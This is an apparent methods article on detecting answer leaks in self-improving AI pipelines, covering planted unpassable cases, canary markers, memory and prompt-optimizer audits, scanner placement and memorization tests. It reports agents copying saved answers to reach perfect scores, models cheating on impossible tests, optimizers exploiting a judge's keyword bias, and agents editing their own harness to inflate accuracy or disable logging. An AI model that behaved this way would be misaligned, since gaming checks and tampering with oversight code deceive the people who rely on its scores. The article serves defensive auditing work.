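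Invariance tests require the auditor to know what the actor reads. The auditor can instead add an unpassable case and check what the actor produces. The case's reference answer is wrong or arbitrary, so an actor that passes has probably seen that answer.

Wahi discovered the idea by accident. One of 47 contract-analysis cases mistakenly required the agent to report a period in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract would lead to that answer, yet some agents passed all 47 cases. They had file access and had copied the expected answers from the results of earlier runs saved in their workspace.

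In a clean, isolated environment, the score was 68.1% (32 of 47). Across six sets of cases, the agents that could read saved answers always scored 100%, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. These are single runs, and the clean ones also had no file tools. The missing tools might have lowered some scores, because in one baseline four cases timed out when the agent kept trying to use them. The agents with access to saved answers clearly copied them, but copying may not account for the whole gap of 31.9 percentage points.

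An agent that passes each case 68.1% of the time would pass all 47 by luck about once in 70 million attempts, assuming the cases are independent. A perfect score would therefore have been suspicious even without the unpassable case, but only to someone who knew the clean score. The unpassable case is more useful with a stronger agent. An agent that passes each case 98% of the time would get a perfect score in 39% of attempts, so a perfect score alone would be weak evidence of a leak.

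Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and treats a perfect total score as a sign of a leak. Checking the planted case directly is more sensitive, because an agent might copy the planted answer but fail an ordinary case, which would keep its total below perfect. The planted answer should also be stored everywhere the real answers are, including caches and backups. This test can't detect a leak from an old public copy of the benchmark, because that copy doesn't contain the planted answer.

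Unlike a marker in a prompt, a pass can show that the actor used the leaked information. This inference can go wrong because an honest actor may pass by luck, the case may be defective, or an actor with the answer may still fail.

### An honest pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides some evidence about honest passes. It changes the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradict the task descriptions. For example, a test might expect a function to return 3 when the description implies 2. In another version, the tests contradict each other. The researchers told the agents to follow the description and counted any pass as cheating.

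The agents could normally read the tests, so these passes show a willingness to cheat, not a leak. When the researchers hid the tests, passes fell to nearly zero, and most of the remaining ones seemed to come from programs that the agents had written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests. Similarly, an actor in a pipeline can pass by answering "60 or 90 days" if the judge accepts any answer that contains the reference.

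When leaks are rare, even a small chance of an honest pass makes a pass much weaker evidence of a leak. Suppose 5% of runs have a leak and an actor with the answer always uses it. If honest actors pass the case 1% of the time, about 84% of passes come from leaks, but if they pass 10% of the time, only about 34% do.

The auditor can limit this chance by picking the reference answer at random. For a copy of the lease question, the auditor could fix the wording of the case and then have software choose one of 20 wrong notice periods. An honest actor that gives a single answer has at most a 5% chance of matching it, however it tends to answer, and at most a 1 in 400 chance of matching two such cases. A random 16-character code makes a lucky match practically impossible, but it also looks stranger to an actor that finds it.

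### A defective case

A test case meant to be impossible to pass may still be passable. Zhong and colleagues had a model write the contradictory tests, then ran each one against the original correct solution and against an empty change, both of which should fail. One of the two passed in 8.8% of the altered tests in one version of SWE-bench and 3.4% in the other. They removed these tasks.

A test case can't reveal a leak if even an actor that has the answer fails it, for example because a broken scoring script rejects every submission. An audit that relied on such cases could miss a serious leak because no actor would pass them.

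Three trial submissions can find both kinds of defect before the case goes into use:

| Submission | Correct result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fail | The scoring may pass everything |
| The best honest answer | Fail | An honest actor can pass |
| The planted reference answer | Pass | The case cannot detect a leak |

The auditor should repeat these checks when the judge changes. If the judge is a language model, the auditor should also test each submission several times, because a judge that accepts the honest answer one time in ten will produce false alarms.

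### An actor that fails on purpose

An agent that reads the answers could recognize the planted case and fail it deliberately. Wahi acknowledges this possibility but has not observed it. An agent could also fail without meaning to hide anything, if it decides the reference answer is wrong and gives the correct one.

The same access can produce very different pass rates, depending on the model's prompt and training. On one version of ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of tasks with a loosely worded prompt and in 1% when a strict prompt told it to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, in coding environments that rewarded cheating, and its cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

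Given these figures, a failed case may prove little. If an actor with the answer uses it 54% of the time, three independent cases have a 90% chance of producing at least one pass. If the actor uses it 1% of the time, three cases have a 3% chance, and reaching 95% would take about 300 cases. An auditor can estimate this rate by giving the planted answers to a test copy of the actor. If the copy rarely uses them, a real run with no passes is weak evidence against a leak.

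A more plausible wrong answer should help. For a lease that requires 90 days, "73 days" is wrong, but it looks more like a real answer than a demand to report a period does. Planted cases should also stay out of the score the optimizer receives, because otherwise it would be rewarded for teaching the actor wrong answers.

Researchers have also built cheating tests in which every task has an honest solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures whether agents take shortcuts when they don't have to, and contrasts this setup with impossible tasks, which agents can pass only by cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants a shortcut in the public part of a dataset but not in a held-out part, then measures how much better the agent does on the public part.

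An auditor could adapt this comparison by randomly dividing ordinary cases into two groups. The answers to the first group go into the pipeline, while a person keeps the others elsewhere until the run is over. An actor that reads leaked answers should do better on the first group, and there is no unusual case to reveal the test. With 100 cases in each group and a pass rate near 68% without leaks, the gap would have to be about 13 percentage points to stand out from chance. In a self-improving loop, overfitting could also cause a gap, because only the first group can supply scores during the run.

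## Auditing experience summaries and adaptive prompts

In a self-improving loop, a leaked answer can pass through several models before it affects a score. One model turns the judge's comment into a note, another reads the note in a later round, and an optimizer writes information from the note into the next prompt. Any of these models may drop the marker, so an auditor has to scan for it at every step and also use checks that don't rely on markers.

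### How a judge's comment becomes an instruction

*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) describes a system that deliberately passes on a judge's comments. The actor writes a text, and the judge scores it against a private rubric and explains what was wrong. The actor turns the explanation into a general lesson and saves it in a file. Before a later task, the actor lists the file names, opens those that look relevant, and writes with their lessons in its context. In one example, the judge notes that a paragraph lacks "synesthetic language", and the saved lesson recommends "colors that sound, sounds that taste".

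The actor has now learned one of the rubric's criteria without ever opening the rubric. Across 12 mixed writing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.78 with feedback and memory, compared with 0.52 without them. Gallego wants the actor to learn the rubric this way. In a pipeline that permits only scores as feedback, the same lesson would be a leak, even though it copies almost nothing from the rubric.

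In GEPA, a program that repeatedly edits a prompt and tests the new versions, feedback reaches the prompt in fewer steps. When Choi and colleagues used it to improve the questions in their canary tests, it sent the rewriting model the current question, followed by examples with their inputs, outputs and feedback. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) uses GEPA to produce guidelines for people who write prompts. Its optimizer also receives the reference answer to every example, because the answers show what information people tend to leave out.

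Suppose a pipeline combines a memory like Gallego's with an optimizer like GEPA. It should pass on only scores, but a bug lets through the judge's rationale for task 57, the lease question:

| Step | Text after this step | Where to scan |
|---|---|---|
| Judge writes a rationale | "Criterion k7m2xq9tr4wz8hcn: the actor wrote 60 days, but the lease requires 90" | Judge's output, to confirm that it contains a marker |
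| Memory writer reads it | The same text | The request to the memory writer |
| Memory writer saves a lesson | "Tenants give three months' notice, not two" | The new file and its name |
| Actor reads the lesson in a later round | The same lesson | The tool result and the next request |
| Optimizer reads a record of that round | The lesson, quoted in the record | The request to the optimizer |
| Optimizer writes a new prompt | "For leases, assume a notice period of three months" | The new prompt, before anyone uses it |

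The marker disappears when the memory writer saves the lesson, but the answer still reaches the prompt. A string search can therefore catch this leak only in the request to the memory writer.

### Why a leak can surface many rounds later

A lesson has no effect until something reads it. If the loop tries 20 of its 200 tasks at random each round, task 57 has a 10% chance of appearing in any round. A note that matters only for task 57 would have a 35% chance of going unused for ten rounds. By the time the score changes, someone may have fixed the original bug without knowing that it left anything behind.

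In Gallego's system, reading also depends on file names. The actor has instructions to choose general names such as "research_notes.txt" and avoid names that include a task number. General names make lessons easier to reuse but remove a clue that would help an auditor trace them.

Information can disappear from a summary and come back. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a coding agent that had to remember ten facts while its software repeatedly summarized the conversation to save space. When the agent had no separate memory, all ten facts were missing from 106 of 108 summaries. The other two summaries contained all ten because one of the agent's file searches had happened to find them again, but the next summary lost them. A scan of the latest summary would almost always have found nothing, even though the facts were still in a file the agent could search.

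### What survives a rewrite

Suppose each rewrite keeps a marker 30% of the time and keeps the meaning of the answer 90% of the time:

| When the scan happens | Marker still present | Meaning still present |
|---|---|---|
| Before any rewrite | 100% | 100% |
| After one rewrite | 30% | 90% |
| After two | 9% | 81% |
| After three | 2.7% | 73% |

A large leak is easier to find than a small one. If 100 marked rationales leak and each goes through three independent rewrites, at least one marker survives about 94% of the time. A clean scan of the final prompt is therefore fairly good evidence against a bug that leaks everything, but very weak evidence against one that leaks a single answer.

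The percentages in this example are invented, but experiments support the idea that details disappear faster than general points. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), a model summarized a conversation three times, cutting it to about a sixth of its length each time, with new conversation added in between. At the end, 62.0% of general knowledge survived, compared with 31.5% of facts about particular events. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reduced 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then tested the model on 20 of them. It could still answer 40%, though with so few questions the true figure could be from about 19% to 64%.

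Rewriting can also damage the answer. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, without any memory, solved every problem in a set of visual puzzles. After it built a memory from the correct solutions to those puzzles, it failed 46% of them. An auditor therefore can't rely on a rise in the score to reveal a leak, because a badly summarized answer may lower the score.

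### Summaries that quote

A summary that quotes its sources may keep a canary planted in them. *CanaryBench* tests this with 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics. Each conversation has a 60% chance of receiving a canary, such as an invented email address or phone number. The software sorts the conversations into 54 groups and publishes a summary of each, quoting a few representative messages.

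Of the 52 groups that contained canaries, 50 (96.2%) had at least one in their summary, but only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries (2.8%) leaked. The rates differ because a group has about 56 conversations on average and the summary quotes very few of them. An auditor should therefore mark every record, since with markers on only one record in ten, about 46 of the 51 leaks would have gone unnoticed.

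The benchmark also tests a two-part defence. The software publishes summaries only for groups of at least 25 conversations, and it removes text that looks like an email address, phone number, postal code or canary. With both measures, the number of leaks fell to zero and published summaries fell from 54 to 32.

Removing the small groups can't have eliminated the canaries alone. Only four of the original summaries had no canary, so if the groups were the same in both runs, at least 28 of the remaining 32 would have contained one without the text removal. The text removal step included a pattern written specifically for canaries, so the count of zero partly reflects that pattern, and the step would not have removed "90 days".

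A pipeline that cleans its summaries should scan them for canary markers first, because the cleaning step could delete a marker but leave the answer, and every later scan would then miss the leak. The pipeline should also raise an alarm whenever cleaning deletes a marker.

### Markers in an agent's memory

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues at the software company Workday measured how well canaries survive in a chat assistant's memory. They hid three canaries in each of 500 chat histories, in sentences such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". The memory stored the user's full messages, a list of key personal facts, or one sentence per session. The researchers then tried to extract the canaries by asking for them directly, asking what the assistant remembered about the user, and sending instructions that imitated a developer's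 debugging command.

| What the memory stores | Canaries recovered, Gemma 3 12B | Useful recall, Gemma 3 12B | Canaries recovered, GPT-4o-mini | Useful recall, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full messages | 73% | 57% | 70% | 59% |
| Key facts | 29% | 52% | 28% | 54% |
| One sentence per session | 27% | 50% | 2% | 52% |

Useful recall is the share of ordinary questions about the user that the assistant answered correctly. Storing only key facts reduced canary recovery by about 60% on both models but reduced useful recall by only five percentage points. This is good for privacy, which Chen and colleagues were studying, but it is a problem for auditors. If a summarizer keeps the useful information and drops the canary, a string search will miss most leaks.

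An auditor should search the memory files directly instead of asking the model about them. GPT-4o-mini refused the fake debugging commands every time, so that test recovered nothing even when the memory held the full messages.

The team also deleted canaries from 50 of the histories and repeated the questions. When the memory held key facts and the software deleted only the original message, the canary was still recoverable from the summary in 21% of cases on Gemma and 22% on GPT-4o-mini, about the same as with no deletion. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned messages, deleting the summary, or replacing the canary with "[REDACTED]" everywhere reduced the rate to zero.

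Chen and colleagues point out that these figures count only exact copies, so the information may remain even when the count is zero. If a canary had leaked together with "90 days", replacing the canary would have left the answer in place. It is safer to delete every summary made from the leaked text and write new ones from clean sources.

### Recording where each lesson came from

Deleting everything made from a leaked text requires a record of what was made from it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes keeping such a record whenever text moves between an agent's prompt, history, memory and environment. For a memory entry, the software saves which texts the entry's writer read, a hash of each, and labels such as their sensitivity. The entry inherits those labels. If a lesson's sources include a judge's rationale, the auditor can reject the lesson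 without using a model, even if the lesson's marker has disappeared.

Auditors can also use the record to settle cases that they can't settle by reading the text. Suppose the optimizer adds "residential leases require 90 days' notice" to the prompt. This could be a legal rule that applies to every lease or the answer to task 57. Wahi faced the same difficulty with contract rules and concluded that a rule from a published standard is acceptable but one that the optimizer inferred from the failing test cases is not, even if the two rules are identical.

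A drawback is that one text labelled forbidden makes the whole summary forbidden, even if the other 50 texts it covers are permitted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing differently labelled material separately. The record also has to be nearly complete. They cite a study of shared memory in which blocking the measured leakage required recording 75% to 90% of the connections between entries.

### Searching for copied text

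Richter and colleagues can't withhold the reference answers, because their method depends on them. They limit copying instead. A model writes a prompt with the reference answer in view, and a program breaks the prompt, the answer and the user's original question into short overlapping sequences of characters. It then calculates

overlap = (sequences in both the prompt and the answer, but not in the question) / (sequences in the answer, but not in the question).

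If the overlap exceeds a set limit, the program discards the prompt and tries another. After a fixed number of failures, it uses the original question.

This works well against long copied passages but badly against short answers. Suppose the reference answer is a 1,000-character explanation that ends with "90 days", and the program uses sequences of five characters. The explanation has up to 996 such sequences, and "90 days" has three. A prompt that states the answer could have an overlap of only 0.3%. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses paraphrases and bare conclusions, so they also reject prompts with phrases such as "The final answer is" and tell the writing model not to reveal the answer.

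Feedback sometimes gives away an answer without stating it. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) includes a question that asks students to match causes with effects. The feedback never names the correct option, but it explains how some of the pairs fit together, and only one option is consistent with that explanation. A search for copied or paraphrased text would not find this leak. An auditor might detect it by asking a second model to answer the question once with the feedback and once without.

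As with the security judge described earlier, the safest feedback comes from a model that hasn't seen the answer. In the main experiments of *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model comments on a student model's mistakes without seeing the solution. The researchers withheld the solution because smaller models tend to reveal it by accident.

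### MetaShare's leak check

*MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that rewrite their own code. The system records each change with a short description and its effect on the score, and later agents read these records. Every ten generations, a separate model reviews the records and suggests kinds of change that no agent has tried. Its suggestions go into the prompts of later agents, so its input must not reveal what the tasks are.

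A program prepares a digest that contains only the type of each change, its effect on the score and the lines of code it added. The program replaces forbidden terms in the code with "DOMAIN". These terms include the names of tasks, benchmarks and programming languages, as well as file extensions and expressions such as "4/10" or "60 tasks".

The program searches the suggestions in the model's reply for forbidden terms. If it finds one, it prompts the model to rewrite the list, identifying the term. The model gets only one retry. If the new list also fails, the program discards it and keeps using the last list that passed.

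The program removes every task name from the digest, but it checks the reply only for names that contain a hyphen or have at least 12 characters. Some task names are ordinary words, such as "counter", and if the program checked for those too, it would reject harmless advice such as "generate counter-examples".

Bhutani and colleagues later searched all 34 lists of suggestions for the 60 task names in their coding benchmark. The only matches were two ordinary words, "counter" and "accumulate". They also found no task names in 812 stored records of changes. This is reassuring for the coding tasks, but the program took its task names from that benchmark alone, so it checked the other four subject areas only against the general lists of terms. The program also checks only the suggestions. The records of changes go straight to later agents, with descriptions that a model wrote after reading the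 code.

An auditor could use the same design but forbid all 800 markers and any reference answers long enough to be distinctive. However, the retry prompt includes the phrase to avoid, so the model can easily express the same information in other words and pass the second search. If the forbidden phrase is a marker or an answer, it is better to find out how the model got it and start again from clean input.

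### The safeguards in PROCTOR

Wahi's system, PROCTOR, divides prompt optimization among several models. A Critic explains why cases failed, an Optimizer drafts a change to the prompt, and a Teacher approves or rejects the draft. None of the three has tools, and each starts fresh in every round. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies approved changes only if they pass some simple automatic checks. The Teacher can't overrule a failed check.

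Before the first round, the coordinator sets aside about a fifth of the cases and never changes the selection. The three models don't see these held-out cases, and the coordinator reads only the overall pass rate on them. PROCTOR has no held-out set for suites with fewer than 20 cases, because the result would mean very little.

The Teacher also looks for memorized answers. It rejects a change that copies about ten or more consecutive words from a training case, or that includes a name found in only one case. A change may add at most one example, which must use invented names and state a general principle. The Teacher is a language model, so it may overlook a copied passage. A short program could find them more reliably with almost no compute, but neither method would detect a two-word answer.

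In about 50 rounds across ten suites, the automatic checks and tests rejected or reversed 13 changes or results:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The new text told the actor to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder had replaced the judge's rubric | 1 |
| The actor passed an unpassable case | 1 |

Only the unpassable case is direct evidence of a leak, although the three instructions to read files or run commands could have caused one. The table has no entry for copied passages, so it doesn't show how well the search for them works. The Teacher had approved all six changes that lowered the pass rate, including one that reduced it from 88.9% to 33.3%.

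Wahi's best evidence that PROCTOR's improvements are real comes from a suite of 100 cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. This is encouraging, but the held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite often changed the result by one case.

### When the permitted score is the leak

Like an actor that keeps resubmitting answers, an optimizer can learn the labels from scores alone. Suppose all 200 tasks have yes-or-no answers. If the judge reports a pass or fail for each task, one round reveals every label, because the other answer is correct wherever the actor failed. If the judge reports only the total, the optimizer can learn all the labels in 200 rounds by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the total rises or falls.

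The number of possible scores limits how much information each score can carry. A total between 0 and 200 carries at most log₂(201), or about 7.65 bits, so ten rounds can reveal at most 76.5 bits. If the 200 labels are random, no strategy can reliably determine all of them in fewer than 27 rounds. If the judge only accepts or rejects each new prompt, ten rounds can reveal at most 10 bits. An auditor can calculate this limit for any pipeline from the number of scores and the possible values of each.

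Scores can mislead even if nobody tries to extract the labels. Suppose an optimizer tests 100 prompts, each with a true pass rate of 50%. On 200 tasks, the best of them will score about 59% by luck, and the optimizer will keep it as an improvement. Retrying can also raise scores. In experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, the share of olympiad mathematics problems that student models solved rose by 20.7 percentage points over ten attempts without any written feedback. Each exchange ended at the first correct answer, so the pass-or-fail check alone determined when the student tried again.

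An optimizer can also learn which features of an answer raise the judge's score. In one of Wahi's suites, the judge compared the actor's explanations with a reference explanation and favored certain keywords. The optimizer made the actor begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the actor was no better at finding problems in the contracts. Wahi found nothing in the change history that had pointed the optimizer to the keywords.

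*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a way to reuse a held-out set safely by comparing each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the method returns the training result, which reveals very little about the held-out cases. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler rule for competitions, which publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin.

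These methods would help a pipeline that tests many prompts on a large held-out set. With 19 held-out cases, noise would hide most real improvements. The methods also wouldn't have prevented the rise from 23.1% to 80.0%, because a judge that rewards certain keywords will probably reward them in the held-out cases too. A person or a different judge has to grade some of the work to detect that problem.

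### Agents that can edit the scanner

Some self-improving agents can change their own harness, the code that runs the model, scores its work and saves the results. If the harness includes the scanner or the code that captures prompts, the agent can change that too. For example, an agent that shortens its logs to save space could accidentally remove the text the scanner was supposed to search.

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for edits that make results look better without improving the agent, or that break rules about access, records or procedure. In one example, two lines in a much larger change replaced the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

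To test how well language models detect such edits, they had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into real code changes. Each pair had a harmful edit and a harmless one with the same apparent purpose. GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen for the main audit because of its low cost, found 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% and wrongly flagged 9.3%, at about 30 times the cost.

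They then used Luna to examine published runs of five systems:

| System | Rounds with at least one finding |
|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% |
| DGM | 63.1% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% |
| AFlow | 18.3% |

These rates may be too high, because one round can contain many edits. If a round has ten harmless edits and Luna has a 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it will flag the round 48% of the time. The researchers manually inspected only a sample of Luna's findings, so most of the findings depend on the model's judgment alone. The findings also cover many problems besides leaks.

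The persistence results are more worrying for an auditor. In HyperAgents and DGM, some edits that Luna flagged in the first ten rounds were still in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds. The final agents averaged 5.2 flagged edits in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. In DGM, 30% of all findings concerned the code that records results, which is the code a log scanner depends on. If an early edit disables part of the scanner, all later rounds could appear clean.

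The scanner should therefore run outside anything the agent can edit. Shah and Kathrotia keep their audit records in a store that the agent can't modify, but they also assume that nobody has altered the harness, which fails when the agent's job is to rewrite the harness. Capturing requests at the network connection, in a separate container, avoids this problem as long as the agent has no other way to reach a model.

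Checking the agent's proposed changes is useful but doesn't replace this separation. MetaShare accepts a change only if it applies cleanly, compiles and alters between 5 and 300 lines in two permitted files. But a change that edits one of those files can also create new files, which the system installs without checking. Bhutani and colleagues describe the check as a basic filter and don't rely on it for containment.

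The auditor should also repeat the positive controls in every round, in case one of the agent's edits has broken the scan.

### A scanning schedule

A string search is cheap enough to run whenever the pipeline saves text. The slower checks can wait until a new prompt is about to go into use or the team is about to publish a result:

| When | What to check | What should stop the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
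| Each write to a log, memory or summary | Everything the writing model read, and what it wrote, before any text removal; the list of sources | A marker, or a source that the writer should not have read |
| Each new prompt, before use | The whole prompt and the optimizer's request; passages of ten or more words copied from judge-only information; distinctive reference answers; a model's review for paraphrases | A marker or copied passage; a missed deliberate leak; a specific rule with no permitted source |
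| Each release of a result or agent | Every file the agent can open, including unread notes and old prompts; all changes to the harness; an invariance test with the memory rebuilt; the number of scores returned; a sample of work graded by someone else | Any failed check, or a scanner that differs from the original |

The check on each write matters most for markers, because the team can scan the text before a model first rewrites it. A team that scans only at release may be searching text that several models have already rewritten.

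Reviewing each new prompt with a model should add little to total token use. In Wahi's run with 100 cases, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, while testing the prompt used about 45 million. A review that used ten times as many tokens as those three models combined would have increased the total by only about 0.3%.

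## Testing whether hidden information entered the model's weights

Some pipelines also train the actor on its own past runs. If a judge's rationale gets into the training data, the sink is the model itself. The auditor can't search the weights for the canary k7m2xq9tr4wz8hcn, because training turns text into small changes to billions of numbers. The auditor can only prompt the model and examine what it writes or the probabilities it assigns to different continuations.

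### Scan the training files first

Searching the training files for planted text takes much less computing time than testing the model for it. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on about 466,000 emails took 128 chip-hours for a model with 12 billion parameters. Testing that model for planted text took about five more chip-hours. A string search on one ordinary processor could read the emails, which contain at most about two billion characters, in minutes.

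Searching the training files is also more conclusive than querying the model. A hit proves that the marked text was in the training data, and the registry shows where the text came from. If a model doesn't produce a marker, the marker may not have been in its training data, the model may not have learned it, or a different prompt may be needed to elicit it.

The scan should read the exact examples that the training program uses, after any shortening and formatting. In fine-tuning, each example usually has an input, which the model only reads, and a target, which it learns to write. The scan should record whether each marker was in the input or the target, because this strongly affects what the model remembers.

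Testing the model is still useful when another company does the training and won't show its files. It can also help a team that has found a leak decide whether to retrain.

### How to measure what a model remembers

In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues developed the method that most later tests build on. They added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the combined text. When they gave the model the sentence up to "078-", it completed the number. They had stopped training before the model began to overfit, so overtraining can't explain why it could complete the number.

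Many secrets leave weaker traces, which show up only in the model's probabilities. But a high probability doesn't prove that the model saw a text. Any good model of English will assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", whichever of them was in its training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore rank each planted string by probability against others of the same form. For example, they compare "The random number is 281265017" with the same sentence containing other numbers.

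The resulting measure is called *exposure*. If there are *N* candidates and the planted one has rank *r*,

exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*.

For a four-digit code, *N* is 10,000:

| Rank of the planted code | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 |
| 10 | 9.97 |
| 100 | 6.64 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0 |

Each extra point of exposure means the rank number has halved. If the model has learned nothing about the code, the chance of an exposure of *k* or more is about 1 in 2^*k*. An exposure of 7 or more occurs by luck in about one of every 128 codes. In a test with 64 codes, at least one has about a 40% chance of reaching 7 by luck, so a single high value is weak evidence that the model learned the code.

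In the nine-digit example, the planted number ranked first out of a billion possibilities, which gives an exposure of 29.9. The model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

The 16-character markers recommended earlier have 2^80 possible values, far too many to rank. An auditor can instead compare each marker with a sample of unplanted strings of the same form. *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study from October 2026, uses 19,999 of these decoys for codes that have 2^43 possible values. The maximum exposure is therefore log₂ 20,000, or 14.29, and reaching it shows only that the code ranked above all the decoys.

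A code can rank first among the candidates without the model ever writing it, because the model may assign a higher probability to text that isn't a code. An audit should therefore report both the exposure and whether the model produced the code.

### Markers that a model can learn

Random strings are the best markers for searching files but can be poor ones for testing models. Mitchell and colleagues compared them with several alternatives, including emails that a language model wrote at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. An email about a propane delivery to Midland, written at a temperature of 0.8, reads normally, while another written at 2.0 starts as an ordinary business email and then breaks down into fragments.

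For each kind of canary, the team made 6,000 examples. They added half to a collection of emails from the energy company Enron and kept the other half as controls. After fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on the collection, they gave each canary a score:

score = log(probability after training) − log(probability before training).

Training on emails can raise the score of any text that resembles an email, including the controls. The evidence of memorization is therefore the difference in scores between the planted canaries and the controls.

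High-temperature emails gave the clearest difference, and random strings did worse unless the training data contained 30 copies of each. The team fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The add-on seems to have too little capacity to learn pure noise easily. When the team trained all the weights of a smaller model, with ten copies of each canary, random strings worked as well as the high-temperature emails. With the smallest add-on they tried, the best canaries were nearly normal text.

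A pipeline that trains on its own runs may need both a random string for searching the files and an odd but readable sentence for testing the model as markers. The test also needs similar sentences that were never planted, as controls.

The canaries in these tests, repeated ten times each, also made up 6.4% of the training data. The team chose this large share to get clear results. They suggest using fewer canaries in a real model to limit the effect on its performance, but this would make the test less sensitive.

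Pipelines often train one model on text written by another, so the team also tested whether canaries survive that step. The fine-tuned model wrote 100,000 emails. The team trained a second model on these and tested it for the original canaries. They compared this with a simpler method that counts pairs of adjacent tokens (words or pieces of words) in the emails. For canaries written at a temperature of 2.0, the results were:

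| Copies of each canary | Method | Found at 1% false alarms | Found at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Second model | 32.7% | 64.5% |
| 10 | Counting pairs | 1.5% | 11.2% |
| 3 | Second model | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| 3 | Counting pairs | 1.5% | 11.0% |

Random guessing would find 1% and 10%. With ten copies, the canaries clearly influenced the generated emails, but counting pairs could barely detect this influence, and a search for exact strings would probably have missed most of it too. With three copies, even the second model did only slightly better than guessing. Writing the emails and training the second model took about 930 chip-hours for each kind of canary, so few teams would run this test after every change.

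### Separating copying from memory

*Unmasking the Secret Code* shows how badly an audit can go wrong if it confuses memory with copying from the prompt.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify questions from bank customers. They added 64 canaries, each with an invented customer name and a four-digit code. The model always had to write the code in its answer. In some training runs, the input also showed the code, and in others it had "[redacted]" in that place. The researchers then tested the models with the code visible, hidden or replaced by a different one:

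| Code in the training input | Code in the test prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | The model writes the original code every time |
| Visible | Replaced | The model writes the new code every time |
| Visible | Hidden | Median exposure below 1.2, after 64 appearances in training |
| Hidden | Hidden | Median exposure of 13.29, the maximum, after 16 appearances |

The two rows after the first test show that the model had learned to copy whatever code it was given and had retained almost no information about the original codes. An auditor who ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that the model had memorized every code.

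The likely reason is that training rewards the model for predicting its target. If the code is in the input, the model can copy it without learning to connect it with the customer's name. The model can predict a hidden code only by learning that connection.

Experiments with images gave similar results. Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to type a code from a screenshot. When the code was visible during training, median exposure was only 1.39 after 128 appearances, measured with the code hidden. When the code was hidden during training, exposure reached the maximum after four appearances. When the researchers replaced a visible code, the model typed the new one 91.2% of the time.

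Disguised codes produced intermediate results. In one test, the screenshot showed the code with its characters reversed, shifted along the alphabet, or both, and the instruction described how to recover the original. After four appearances, the median exposure was between 1.2 and 1.9 with reversal alone, 3.05 with a shift of four places, and 8.76 with that shift and a full reversal. The model seemed to rely more on memory when the code was harder to work out from the input.

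This suggests that two training leaks could have very different effects on the lease question in task 57. If a bug puts the rubric in the training input and "90 days" in the target, the model may learn to copy answers from rubrics, which won't help it when the rubric is absent. A program might instead use the rubric to write the target but leave the rubric out of the input. Then, if the lease is too hard for the model to interpret, memorizing the answer is the easiest way to predict the target. The second leak is probably more likely to raise later scores, although the experiments tested invented codes, not answers that a model could work out.

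An auditor should run all three tests, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. If the model produces the secret only in the visible test, it is copying the secret from the prompt.

### How timing and other canaries change the result

The same number of appearances can produce very different exposures. The OpenAI researchers showed GPT-OSS-20B each code eight times, in the first, middle or last fifth of training. They used two schedules for the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. The median exposures were:

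| Part of training | Constant learning rate | Gradually falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

If the learning rate is constant, the model probably forgets early canaries as training continues, so an auditor who plants all the canaries at the end could greatly overestimate how much the model remembers from the rest of training. If the learning rate falls, the same auditor could greatly underestimate it, because the last examples probably change the weights too little to be remembered.

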